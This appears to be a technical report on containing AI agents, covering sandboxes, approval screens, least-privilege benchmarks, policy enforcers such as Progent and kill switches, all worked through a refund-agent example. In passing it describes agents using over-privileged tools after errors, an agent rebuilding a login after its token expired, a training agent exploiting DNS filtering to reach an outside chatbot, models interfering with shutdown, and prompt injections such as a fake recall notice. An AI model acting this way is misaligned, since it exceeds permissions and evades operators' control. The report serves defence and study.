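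An operator also has to confirm that the sandbox is running. On GitLab's platform, if a job's sandbox cannot start, the job runs without it and logs a warning, unless an administrator has set such jobs to fail. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, these jobs should fail by default. The label "sandbox" also guarantees little. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale of enforcement from 0 to 4, where level 1 means limits that the program inside can ignore.

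### Containers and small virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs go through it to reach files, memory and the network. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the host machine's kernel with every other container on that machine. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that one flaw in that kernel is enough for a program to escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor helps enforce the boundary between the virtual machine and the host. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel must still break through that boundary to reach the host.

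Creating a virtual machine for every task used to be too slow. MicroVMs reduce the delay by leaving out most of the devices that a full virtual machine imitates. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every job its own microVM using Firecracker, software that starts one in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Another option, gVisor, keeps the container but puts a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This exposes less of the host's kernel but slows programs that make many requests to the operating system.

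Microsoft chose microVMs because its agents run arbitrary code and it wanted each agent to have its own kernel and still start quickly. Anthropic varies the method by product. It uses gVisor for code run on its own servers, the operating system's built-in restrictions for Claude Code on developers' computers, and a full virtual machine for Cowork, whose users often can't judge a technical command.

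A microVM seems the better default for a company running code that a stranger's email may have influenced. The choice of isolation may still matter less than the rules around it. In Anthropic's experience, the established isolation software held, but Anthropic's own allowlist proxy failed. Stronger isolation also prevented customers' security software from monitoring the agent, so their administrators had to rely on logs exported afterwards.

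An isolated agent can still misuse the access it has. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an AWS sandbox that reduces this risk by checking commands, code, tool calls and network traffic against a policy, using a shared history of what the agent has done. For example, a single rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a customer-data folder, whichever program did the reading. The sandbox also adds software that has to work correctly, and Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the policy.

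### Which actions need approval, and what the approver must see

Neither a sandbox nor a fixed rule can settle some decisions, such as whether the shop should refund a customer whose story is plausible but unproven. OpenAI advises operators to classify production changes, movements of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions as consequential. For each, the operator should define an enforced limit, the approval required and a way to recover.

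Microsoft's current rule for production systems lets agents read data freely, requires a person's approval for changes, and blocks deletions. Under this rule, a refund agent could look up orders on its own, would need approval for each refund, and could never delete a customer's account. Unrestricted reading is safe only if the egress rules stop the agent from disclosing what it reads.

Other platforms have more levels of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes three for OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The user confirms actions with real-world consequences and watches the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and the agent declines the riskiest tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person either to confirm an action or to take control and change the details before it runs.

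Approval is of little use if the approver can't tell what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the resource affected and the destination. Salerno, Gao and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), recommend also showing whether the action can be reversed.

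An accurate description of one step can still mislead the person asked to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the report.

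They asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions on such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
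| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the interval around the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. Hossain and colleagues also recommend tying each approval to the exact action reviewed and checking again if its details change.

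### The cost of asking and the case for sorting actions

The main objection to human approval is that it can defeat the purpose of having an agent. Microsoft says that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". Microsoft's agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one incident.

Constant requests also tire the people who answer them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were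 not working on their own projects and may have taken less care than usual, and Anthropic published the result to support making the classifier the default. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

Setting rules in advance may not spare people this work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed each action individually let through 40% of those seven, while people who first wrote standing rules let through 60%. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Yan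 assigned some of the rule-writing group without randomisation, so the size of the gap is less certain than the tendency to choose "ask".

Software could instead learn from past approvals, but Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference. NVIDIA wants a fresh approval every time an agent needs an exception to its sandbox's limits. This is workable only if exceptions are rare, and a good sandbox helps reduce them. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because commands inside the boundary no longer needed approval. The drawback is that someone must configure the sandbox for each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes.

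Microsoft answers the objection by sorting actions according to operation, target and evidence. Restarting a machine is less serious than shutting it down and releasing its resources, and a disposable test machine matters less than one that other systems depend on. A confirmed fault is stronger evidence than a check that never finished. A guard that operates independently of the agent's reasoning scores each action on all three. Low-risk actions with current evidence go ahead, while those with a critical target or weak evidence wait for a person's approval. A shop could use the same method to let an £8 refund through when the courier's record confirms the loss, and hold it when the courier's system is down.

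Microsoft is still building this layer and calls it the "least settled" part of its design. One difficulty is that the agent's evidence may come from text an attacker wrote. Guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, therefore includes a firmer rule that high-impact actions go to a person regardless of any confidence score, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*.

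### Keeping three capabilities apart

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains why it is dangerous to give an agent untrusted content, private data and a channel to the outside world together, a combination the Frontier Model Forum's brief also warns about. An attacker can plant text in the untrusted content that directs the agent to find the private data and send it out through the channel. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instruction. Willison prefers this approach to filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

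Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the third capability to include changing anything, such as issuing a refund. An agent may have at most two of the three capabilities within a session, and one that needs all three requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant, which could follow the rule by reading only email from trusted senders, working without private data, or limiting what it sends to trusted recipients or messages a person has checked. The refund agent has to read messages from strangers and see their orders, so only the third option is available. Its policy already limits whom it writes to, but refunds also count as changes, so the shop would need to add approval for them.

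The shop could also split the work between two agents. AWS recommends separating the agent that reads untrusted content from the one that takes trusted actions, and giving the reader only minimal, read-only access. The first agent could read each email and pass on only a reason from a fixed list, such as "arrived broken". The second would combine that reason with the order number from the customer's verified account and propose the refund. An instruction injected into an email could still make the first agent choose a false reason, but the injected text would never reach the agent that handles money.

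Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege because the rule does not address agents' own mistakes and a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule can fail to prevent cases like the Azure agent's image upload. It allows an agent that reads only trusted alerts to have both private data and an open network connection, and that agent could send a customer's screenshot to a stranger's server even if nobody attacked it.

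## What tests of least privilege have found

A shop might limit its refund agent to one order and £50 but still let it correct a delivery address through either the ordinary account form or an administrator's tool that edits any customer's record. Researchers have mostly run separate tests of whether a model chooses the less powerful tool and whether controls outside the model block harmful calls while letting useful ones through. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other, because an agent that prefers less powerful tools can still follow an injected instruction, and a policy that permits both tools does not make the agent choose the form.

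### Choosing among tools that all work

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to measure the model's own choices. It has 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that can complete the task alone. Three are ordinary, and three carry more authority than the task needs, for instance because they skip a validation step or expose extra data. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a server being down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. The high-privilege tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns, and calling a high-privilege tool while an ordinary one is still untried counts as a violation.

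Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B, 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Most violations followed an error. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. In one run, with no attacker involved, a user asked an agent based on Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The advising system was briefly unreachable, which is a common kind of failure. The agent then used an administrator's tool that bypassed every enrolment rule, although two other ordinary tools were available.

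Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues applied one such method, AgentAlign, to two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5%. The training teaches models to recognise harmful requests, so it does not teach them to use fewer privileges for harmless ones, such as enrolling a student.

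### Telling the agent which tools are powerful

An agent may choose badly because nothing in its context states how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 tasks on eight models to find out. In one condition they added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In another they instructed the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same level after a failure. A third condition combined the two. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, the largest of the Qwen models they tested, were:

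| What the agent received | Used a high-privilege tool before trying every ordinary one | Used one at any point | Finished the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved ToolPrivBench's official violation rate but hardly changed how often the agent ended up using a high-privilege tool. The agent typically tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then switched to a high-privilege one. ToolPrivBench does not count that as a violation, although a second call to any of the ordinary tools would have worked. The official rate can therefore make agents look much more restrained than they are. With no help, Kimi K2.5 committed a violation in 18.0% of tasks but used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3%.

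The content of the labels mattered. Labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time did not reduce violations on any model. When random numbers replaced 30% of the values in the original labels, the labels kept most of their effect in a smaller test on two Qwen models. This suggests that labels still work with some honest mistakes, but also that an agent would follow a false label. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want labels to come from a source that the agent's input cannot change, which would rule out letting an outside tool supplier grade its own tools.

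Adding labels to the instruction did not help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 30.0% of tasks without a high-privilege tool when given only the instruction, and 20.0% when given the labels as well. It often tried the three ordinary tools, stopped and reported the failure. The benchmark counts this as an unfinished task, though many operators would prefer stopping to forcing the change through.

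An instruction and a set of labels take almost no effort to add, so an operator may as well use them. Removing a high-privilege tool that no task needs would be more reliable, since the Qwen model used one in 39.3% of tasks even with both the instruction and the labels.

### Training agents to use less authority

Yang and colleagues also trained three small models to prefer ordinary tools. The models first learned from example runs, then practised with a reward of 1 for finishing with ordinary tools and −1 for escalating too early. Qwen3-8B's violation rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and all three models kept at least 95% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection. In the practice tasks, as in the benchmark, each ordinary tool failed once and then worked, so some of the gain may come from learning that a retry succeeds, which is not always true of real services.

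Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters in a setting closer to real work. Its commands ran in containers, and its calls to outside tools went through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to services. For each task, they defined how much authority was sufficient along six dimensions:

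- changing data
- running code
- reaching outside the environment
- reading secrets
- affecting many things at once
- leaving lasting changes

Software assessed each action before it ran and again afterwards, based on its effects. Training penalised an agent only for using more authority than the task needed. For example, an agent asked to suggest a patch for a bug would lose reward for editing the file, but an agent asked to copy a record into a database would not lose reward for writing to the database.

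After training on 1,500 tasks, the model completed 98.5% of runs on 500 new tasks correctly and without excess authority, up from 64.4%. Runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test set, the best training run reached 97.6%, while the other two reached about 86%.

The skill transferred poorly to ToolPrivBench, where the trained model's violation rate was 45.0%, against 45.2% before training. A least-privilege instruction lowered the trained model's rate to 37.9% and the untrained model's to 41.2%. Tu and Tu then trained the model further on 400 more tasks, half of them styled after ToolPrivBench, and its rate fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% with the instruction. An operator would need to test such a model on the operator's own tools, including how it behaves when they fail. Tu and Tu recommend the training as an extra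 layer behind permission checks and sandboxes.

### The AgentDojo test

Much of the evidence on enforcement comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Its agents work in a simulated bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office suite. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task hidden in data the agent will read, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes. Software then checks the tool calls and the final state of the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's task succeeded.

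Researchers report this attack success rate alongside the share of user tasks completed. They need both, because a defence that blocked every call would stop every attack.

### How Progent, MiniScope and AgenTRIM decide what to allow

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a default-deny policy for each task. The model receives only the user's request and the list of tools, so outside text cannot influence the first policy. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the list, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack.

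A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocks. It would, so the change needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. This only narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically. If one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the policy model might follow it and propose allowing the email-sending tool. The solver would flag that as an expansion too, and the approver could refuse it.

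With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On ASB, another injection benchmark, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that task completion did not fall substantially on either benchmark. In these tests, they automatically approved every expansion of the policy to represent a careless user. The first policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent read anything untrusted. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Expansions made up only 6% of policy updates.

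GPT-4o is an old model and unusually easy to attack by current standards. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Enforcement prevents fewer attacks on a newer model because fewer would succeed without it.

Progent's rules cover both the tool an agent calls and the arguments it passes. In the same tests, a simpler defence that chose a set of tools at the start and ignored their arguments let more attacks through, and the agent completed fewer tasks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, found that by default they controlled which tools an agent may use but did not authorise each call.

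*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) bases its rules on OAuth scopes, the permission groups that services such as Gmail already publish, rather than having a language model write them. It treats a scope that covers more tools as broader. When the agent submits a plan, an optimisation program finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the planned calls. The user approves any new scopes, and MiniScope checks each call against what the user has granted.

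The tests of MiniScope used the interfaces of ten real applications and requests written by a language model. Proprietary language models asked to choose the permissions themselves found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time, and open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user.

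The December 2025 paper evaluates how small the permissions are, how long the system takes and how much effort it requires from users. It doesn't measure attack success, so its results can't be ranked against Progent's. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope does not directly prevent an attacker from triggering extra calls within a scope the user has already granted. For example, if a user lets the agent send email, an injected instruction to send a different email falls within that permission.

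*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) introduced the step-by-step tool filter mentioned earlier. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) tested a related, risk-aware filter that shows the model a high-risk tool only when the task requires it and a trusted source has confirmed a particular fact, such as the recipient of an email. The paper compared this with a simpler filter that considered only whether the task required the tool. Under attack, all seven models tested made the harmful call in 25% of trials with the simpler filter and in none with the risk-aware one. With either filter, the models completed every task that needed an authorised high-risk action. The risk-aware filter used about 17% more tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge.

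Iyer and Babu's results come from their own synthetic benchmark and are not comparable with AgentDojo figures. The zero also follows almost directly from the design, since the attacks targeted tools that the filter had hidden and the harness would not run a hidden tool. The more informative finding is that the defence depends on keeping attackers from setting the facts that unlock a tool. It collapsed when text from an email could set the "recipient confirmed" fact, because an attacker could then unlock the tool.

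### Who writes the policy

Somebody has to supply the specification that each of these systems enforces. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when writing them by hand. It also warns that hostile text in a tool result could cause a policy update to loosen the rules. Progent's solver addresses this only if someone then refuses the bad expansions of permissions.

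Deriving the policy from the user's request saves that work, but the request may be ambiguous. "Sort out the Henderson order" could mean refunding it, replacing it or cancelling it. A policy that allows all three is too broad, and a policy based on a guess may block what the user wanted. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can lead to more access than necessary.

Progent assumes that the user's request is benign. That is reasonable when an employee instructs an assistant, but a refund agent's request is an email from a stranger, who could be an attacker. If the shop generated a policy from that email instead of from its own template, a customer could ask for broad permissions.

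*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that a task can have several minimal sets of permissions, none of which contains another. For example, an agent might be able to find a delivery date by reading either a customer's emails or their order history. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which is more sensitive. The paper notes that MiniScope settles such cases with a cost formula, and that the reviewers of ToolPrivBench discarded tasks in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous. The benchmark therefore leaves out some of the cases in which an operator would most need guidance.

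The right policy also depends on the request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined "skills", bundles of instructions and code that people download to extend their agents. When a user asked for a chart from one skill that tracked working hours, it also directed the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account. That would be proper if the user had asked for it. The paper's software found actions that went beyond some plausible request in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or nearly 10%. An operator who approves a skill once, based on its description, would miss these actions.

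### A harmful refund under a correct policy

Suppose a customer reports that the kettle from order 4417 arrived with a scratched lid. The shop's usual remedy is a new lid, which costs it £4. The agent opens the product page to find the part number. One of the reviews there reads like a staff notice, stating that this model has been recalled and that every owner who complains should receive a full refund. The agent treats this as a real notice and proposes refunding £38.

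The call meets every condition in the shop's policy, so the payment goes through. If fifty owners of that model complain about their lids, the shop pays £1,900 when £200 would have been enough.

The policy is not mistaken, because a customer whose kettle arrived in pieces should get a refund through exactly the same call, with the same order, amount and card. The two cases differ in a fact about the kettle that doesn't appear in the request. Progent would allow the refund if its policy for complaints included refunds, and Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the access a task needs. Iyer and Babu also say their method does not prevent the misuse of an authorised tool.

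The shop could add a condition that the courier has recorded damage or the warehouse has received the kettle back. This would stop the false recall notice from triggering refunds for scratched lids. But an honest customer whose courier recorded no damage would be refused a refund or have to wait for the return to arrive.

### What a fair test should measure

A test of such a condition should record the attacks it stops, the legitimate refunds it refuses, the work it creates for people and the delay it adds. The test should record all four on the same tasks with the same model, because a shop can improve any of them by worsening another.

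Counting successful attacks gives only a crude measure of a defence. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* argues that a single label for attack success can cover anything from an incorrect draft message to deleted files, and proposes measuring the damage instead. For the shop, this would be the money wrongly paid and the records disclosed. Tests should also include attackers who adapt to the defence. *AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple, so a low attack success rate there may not hold against someone who has studied the policy. Shi and colleagues also tested Progent against an adaptive attack that exploits users' mistakes, and report that Progent still reduced attack success substantially.

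Wrongful refusals need their own measure because overall task completion can hide them. At one badly chosen setting, Iyer and Babu's system failed half of the tasks that needed an authorised high-risk tool, but still completed 89% of all tasks because most didn't need one. A good test would also include outside instructions that the agent ought to follow, such as a courier's directions for returning a parcel. According to *StepGuard* (2026), the newer AgentDyn benchmark adds helpful third-party instructions and longer tasks.

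The published figures for user effort are in different units. Progent's 6% is a share of policy updates. If each task involved ten updates, users would get an average of 0.6 approval requests per task, which is a lot for an agent that handles hundreds of emails a day. How well users answer those requests also matters. Shi and colleagues tested approving everything automatically and reviewing everything carefully, but real people in the approval experiments described earlier fell somewhere between the two.

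Measurements of delay should include the time spent waiting for that employee. MiniScope's figure of 1% to 6% covers only the software's overhead, but a refund that needs approval at midnight may wait until nine the next morning.

These studies also don't show whether agents turn to more powerful tools when a policy blocks a call. When Progent blocks a call, it normally returns an error message suggesting that the agent try other tools or arguments. ToolPrivBench found that errors were the most common reason agents turned to more powerful tools, but its errors were all temporary faults unrelated to permissions. Parkinson and colleagues did not combine their labels with enforcement either. An operator who tightens a policy should therefore check what the agent does after a refusal, especially if it can still use a stronger tool.

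## Stopping a running agent and checking that it has stopped

An employee who notices the refund agent issuing forty refunds an hour can end its process or revoke its credentials. A kill switch has to do both, because ending the process leaves the credentials valid and revoking the credentials leaves the process running. OpenAI treats them as separate operations for the same reason.

### What survives a halt and what survives a revocation

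Ending the process stops the model from choosing further actions, but it does not affect a token the agent has already passed to another service, a sub-agent on another machine, or a refund waiting in the payment service's queue. Some hosting platforms also restart any process that ends, as they would a crashed web server, so the agent could be running again within seconds.

If the shop only revokes the credentials, the agent keeps running with everything it has read still in its context, and it may look for another way to get access. For example, when the GitHub token of Microsoft's Azure agent expired, the agent reconstructed the login procedure. Revocation can also be slow to take effect, because many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves, without checking with the issuer whether the token has been cancelled.

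| | After ending the process only | After revoking the credentials only |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Stopped, unless the platform restarts it | Still running, with all it has read |
| A sub-agent on another machine | Still running | Still running, but without access if its credentials depended on the agent's |
| A token held by another service | Valid until it expires | Refused by services that check with the issuer |
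| A refund already in the payment queue | Paid | Usually paid, because the service checked the token on arrival |

If an employee halts the agent and does nothing else, the amount of money still at risk depends on the token's lifetime. Suppose the shop also sells in Ireland, where a second service pays refunds in euros. The agent has given this service a valid token and a long list of orders, and the service pays 20 refunds a minute of €50 each. An employee kills the agent's process just after the service receives a new token.

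```
largest loss    = refunds per minute × amount × minutes left on the token

15-minute token: 20 × €50 × 15 = €15,000
 1-minute token: 20 × €50 ×  1 =  €1,000
```

An agent with a 60-minute token, the longest that AWS recommends, could pay out €60,000 in refunds before the token expired. Revoking the token would stop the refunds almost at once if the service checked each one with the token's issuer. A cap of 200 refunds a day would stop them after ten minutes, when the agent had paid out €10,000.

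A short token lifetime limits only the losses after the agent is stopped. Until somebody intervenes, the authorisation server keeps renewing the token, and each minute costs the shop another €1,000. One-minute tokens also make the shop more dependent on that server, because an outage there would block legitimate refunds within a minute. And if the second service holds a refresh token, it can keep obtaining new tokens after the agent's process has ended, so the calculation no longer gives a maximum loss.

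### The steps of a full stop

OpenAI divides incident response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. For the refund agent, stopping and containing might involve these steps:

1. Refuse new tasks. The ticketing system stops assigning complaints to the agent, and the platform refuses to launch another copy.
2. Halt the process and its sub-agents. The platform needs its own list of everything the agent has started, since a sub-agent elsewhere may outlive its parent.
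3. Revoke credentials and sessions. The authorisation server stops issuing tokens, cancels the existing ones and notifies both payment services.
4. Block egress, so that any process the shop has missed cannot reach the outside world.
5. Disable the affected tools. If the fault might lie in the refund tool, no other agent should be using it either.
6. Cancel queued work, including unpaid refunds, unsent emails and scheduled jobs.
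7. Preserve evidence, such as the agent's context, its files and the logs of every service it used.
8. Verify with each of those services that nothing has happened since the stop.

The third step is harder than it sounds. OpenAI warns that existing session and access tokens can remain valid after a credential broker stops issuing new ones. Someone therefore has to know which services hold them.

The fourth step guards against mistakes in the second. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports on August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. If an agent has started a process nobody knows about, it can't continue its work there unless the process can reach a model. A simple script could still run, but the egress block would stop it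 from sending anything out.

The order of these steps can change with the incident. In the euro example, the service can keep sending money without the agent, so revoking the token is more urgent than killing the process. A good switch would do both at once. The shop also has to plan how to preserve evidence before it halts anything, because deleting a single-use virtual machine destroys the agent's context and any scripts it wrote. Suspending and copying the machine would preserve them. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA call for organisations to preserve model weights and environments as far as an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

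The agent's own report that it has stopped is poor evidence. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends relying on logs that the receiving systems write and the agent cannot alter. The shop would check the payment services' ledgers for the time of the last refund. The same article criticises the October practices for listing the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor while leaving out API tokens and access grants, which a deployed agent uses to act. An operator that monitored only the listed layers could see that the agent's process had ended without noticing that its token still worked.

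### Keeping the switch outside the agent's reach

A stop button that sends the agent a message asking it to finish works only if the model cooperates. Microsoft found that code running beside a check can change or disable it, so a stop routine on the machine where the agent runs code is also vulnerable. In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with another agent's shutdown, although Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* cautions that this does not show they would resist a real shutdown.

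OpenAI's Control Room, which the company announced on 9 November 2026 for its own research jobs, puts the switch between the agent and the model. Each job gets an identifier when it starts and sends it with every request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room before answering. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the engine begins refusing a job's requests within 35 seconds of an order to terminate it. The delay comes from a cache that stores the results of recent checks, a kind of shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

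Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains why OpenAI placed the check on the code paths to its models. Researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, so that code is a bad place for a critical safeguard. Every request to the models has to take one of very few code paths, so a badly written experiment can't accidentally skip a check placed there.

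Control Room also fails closed, meaning no job gets model output while the service is down. A shop that copied this design would stop paying refunds whenever its kill switch broke. That seems acceptable for refunds, but a company using agents to keep a telephone network running might need a backup.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job's own process may continue after Control Room has cut off its model output. A script that the model wrote earlier could still run and use whatever credentials it holds, so Control Room alone does not fully stop an agent. CIOL adds that OpenAI has disclosed no independent results on how well Control Room performs.

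### Narrow stops, wide stops and who may order them

A company can stop one task, one tool, one agent or everything it runs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a switch sold by MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account, and the switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

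OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest affected authority so that useful work can continue. Whether an organization can do this depends on how it has assigned credentials. If ten agents share a credential, revoking it stops all ten. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends listing every agent, dividing them into small groups and giving each workload its own identity, which the cloud platform can cut off. The vendor JetStream Security builds its switch on the same idea. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) reports the company's claim that it can revoke one agent's access while the others keep running, and can reverse the action.

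Stopping only one agent works badly when the same cause affects several. The false recall notice on the kettle's product page would mislead every agent that read it, so if the shop stopped only the first one to overpay, the others could still do so. The shop would do better to disable the refund tool for all of them until someone had removed the notice. When nobody knows the cause yet, it is probably safer to stop more agents than necessary and then let the unaffected ones resume.

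Someone also needs the authority to order a stop. Oren Perez's paper *The Law of Stop* analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable way to stop the system in roughly 80% of them, according to Financial Express. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical. A company with a working switch can still lose time deciding whether the software vendor or its own head of IT may use it.

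An incident during training at OpenAI shows how uncertainty can delay a stop. In August 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company announced that staff were to pause a training run or evaluation immediately if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. In September, an agent in training exploited weak filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, to consult an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, staff were confused about whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

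An automatic trigger avoids that confusion but can go off by mistake. One product, Trust3 AI's Agent DOS, can stop an agent when its security score falls below a set threshold, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to clearly bounded containment actions that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. At the shop, software might pause the refund tool after twenty refunds in an hour, and any employee on duty might be allowed to stop the whole agent. Only a manager should be able to restart it, because a mistaken restart could resume the losses, which would be worse than the delayed refunds caused by a mistaken stop.

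### What CrowdStrike announced

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, announced an AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring agents. CrowdStrike says the switch terminates a running agent, keeps it from relaunching on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cuts off its access to the company's network. An authorised administrator triggers the switch, and the product records each action in an audit log.

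According to the announcement, the switch is available today, but it stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a server that carries agents' traffic to models and other services, and the endpoint is the laptop or server where an agent runs. At launch, the switch could cut an agent off at the gateway but could not yet kill its process on an employee's laptop. An agent that reached its model by another route, or used a model stored on the laptop, might keep running until the endpoint version arrives or the network block takes effect.

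CrowdStrike's product page earlier described a coarser control that cut off access to chosen models and providers for everyone using the gateway. The page listed the ability to stop agents by type as "coming soon".

The announced functions of CrowdStrike's switch do not include revoking credentials or cancelling work in other services. In the hypothetical euro case, the switch might stop the refund agent while the second service kept paying until its token expired. An operator would still need to revoke tokens through its identity system. TechRadar reports that a competing switch from Straiker can suspend an individual agent and revoke its access to tools and data.

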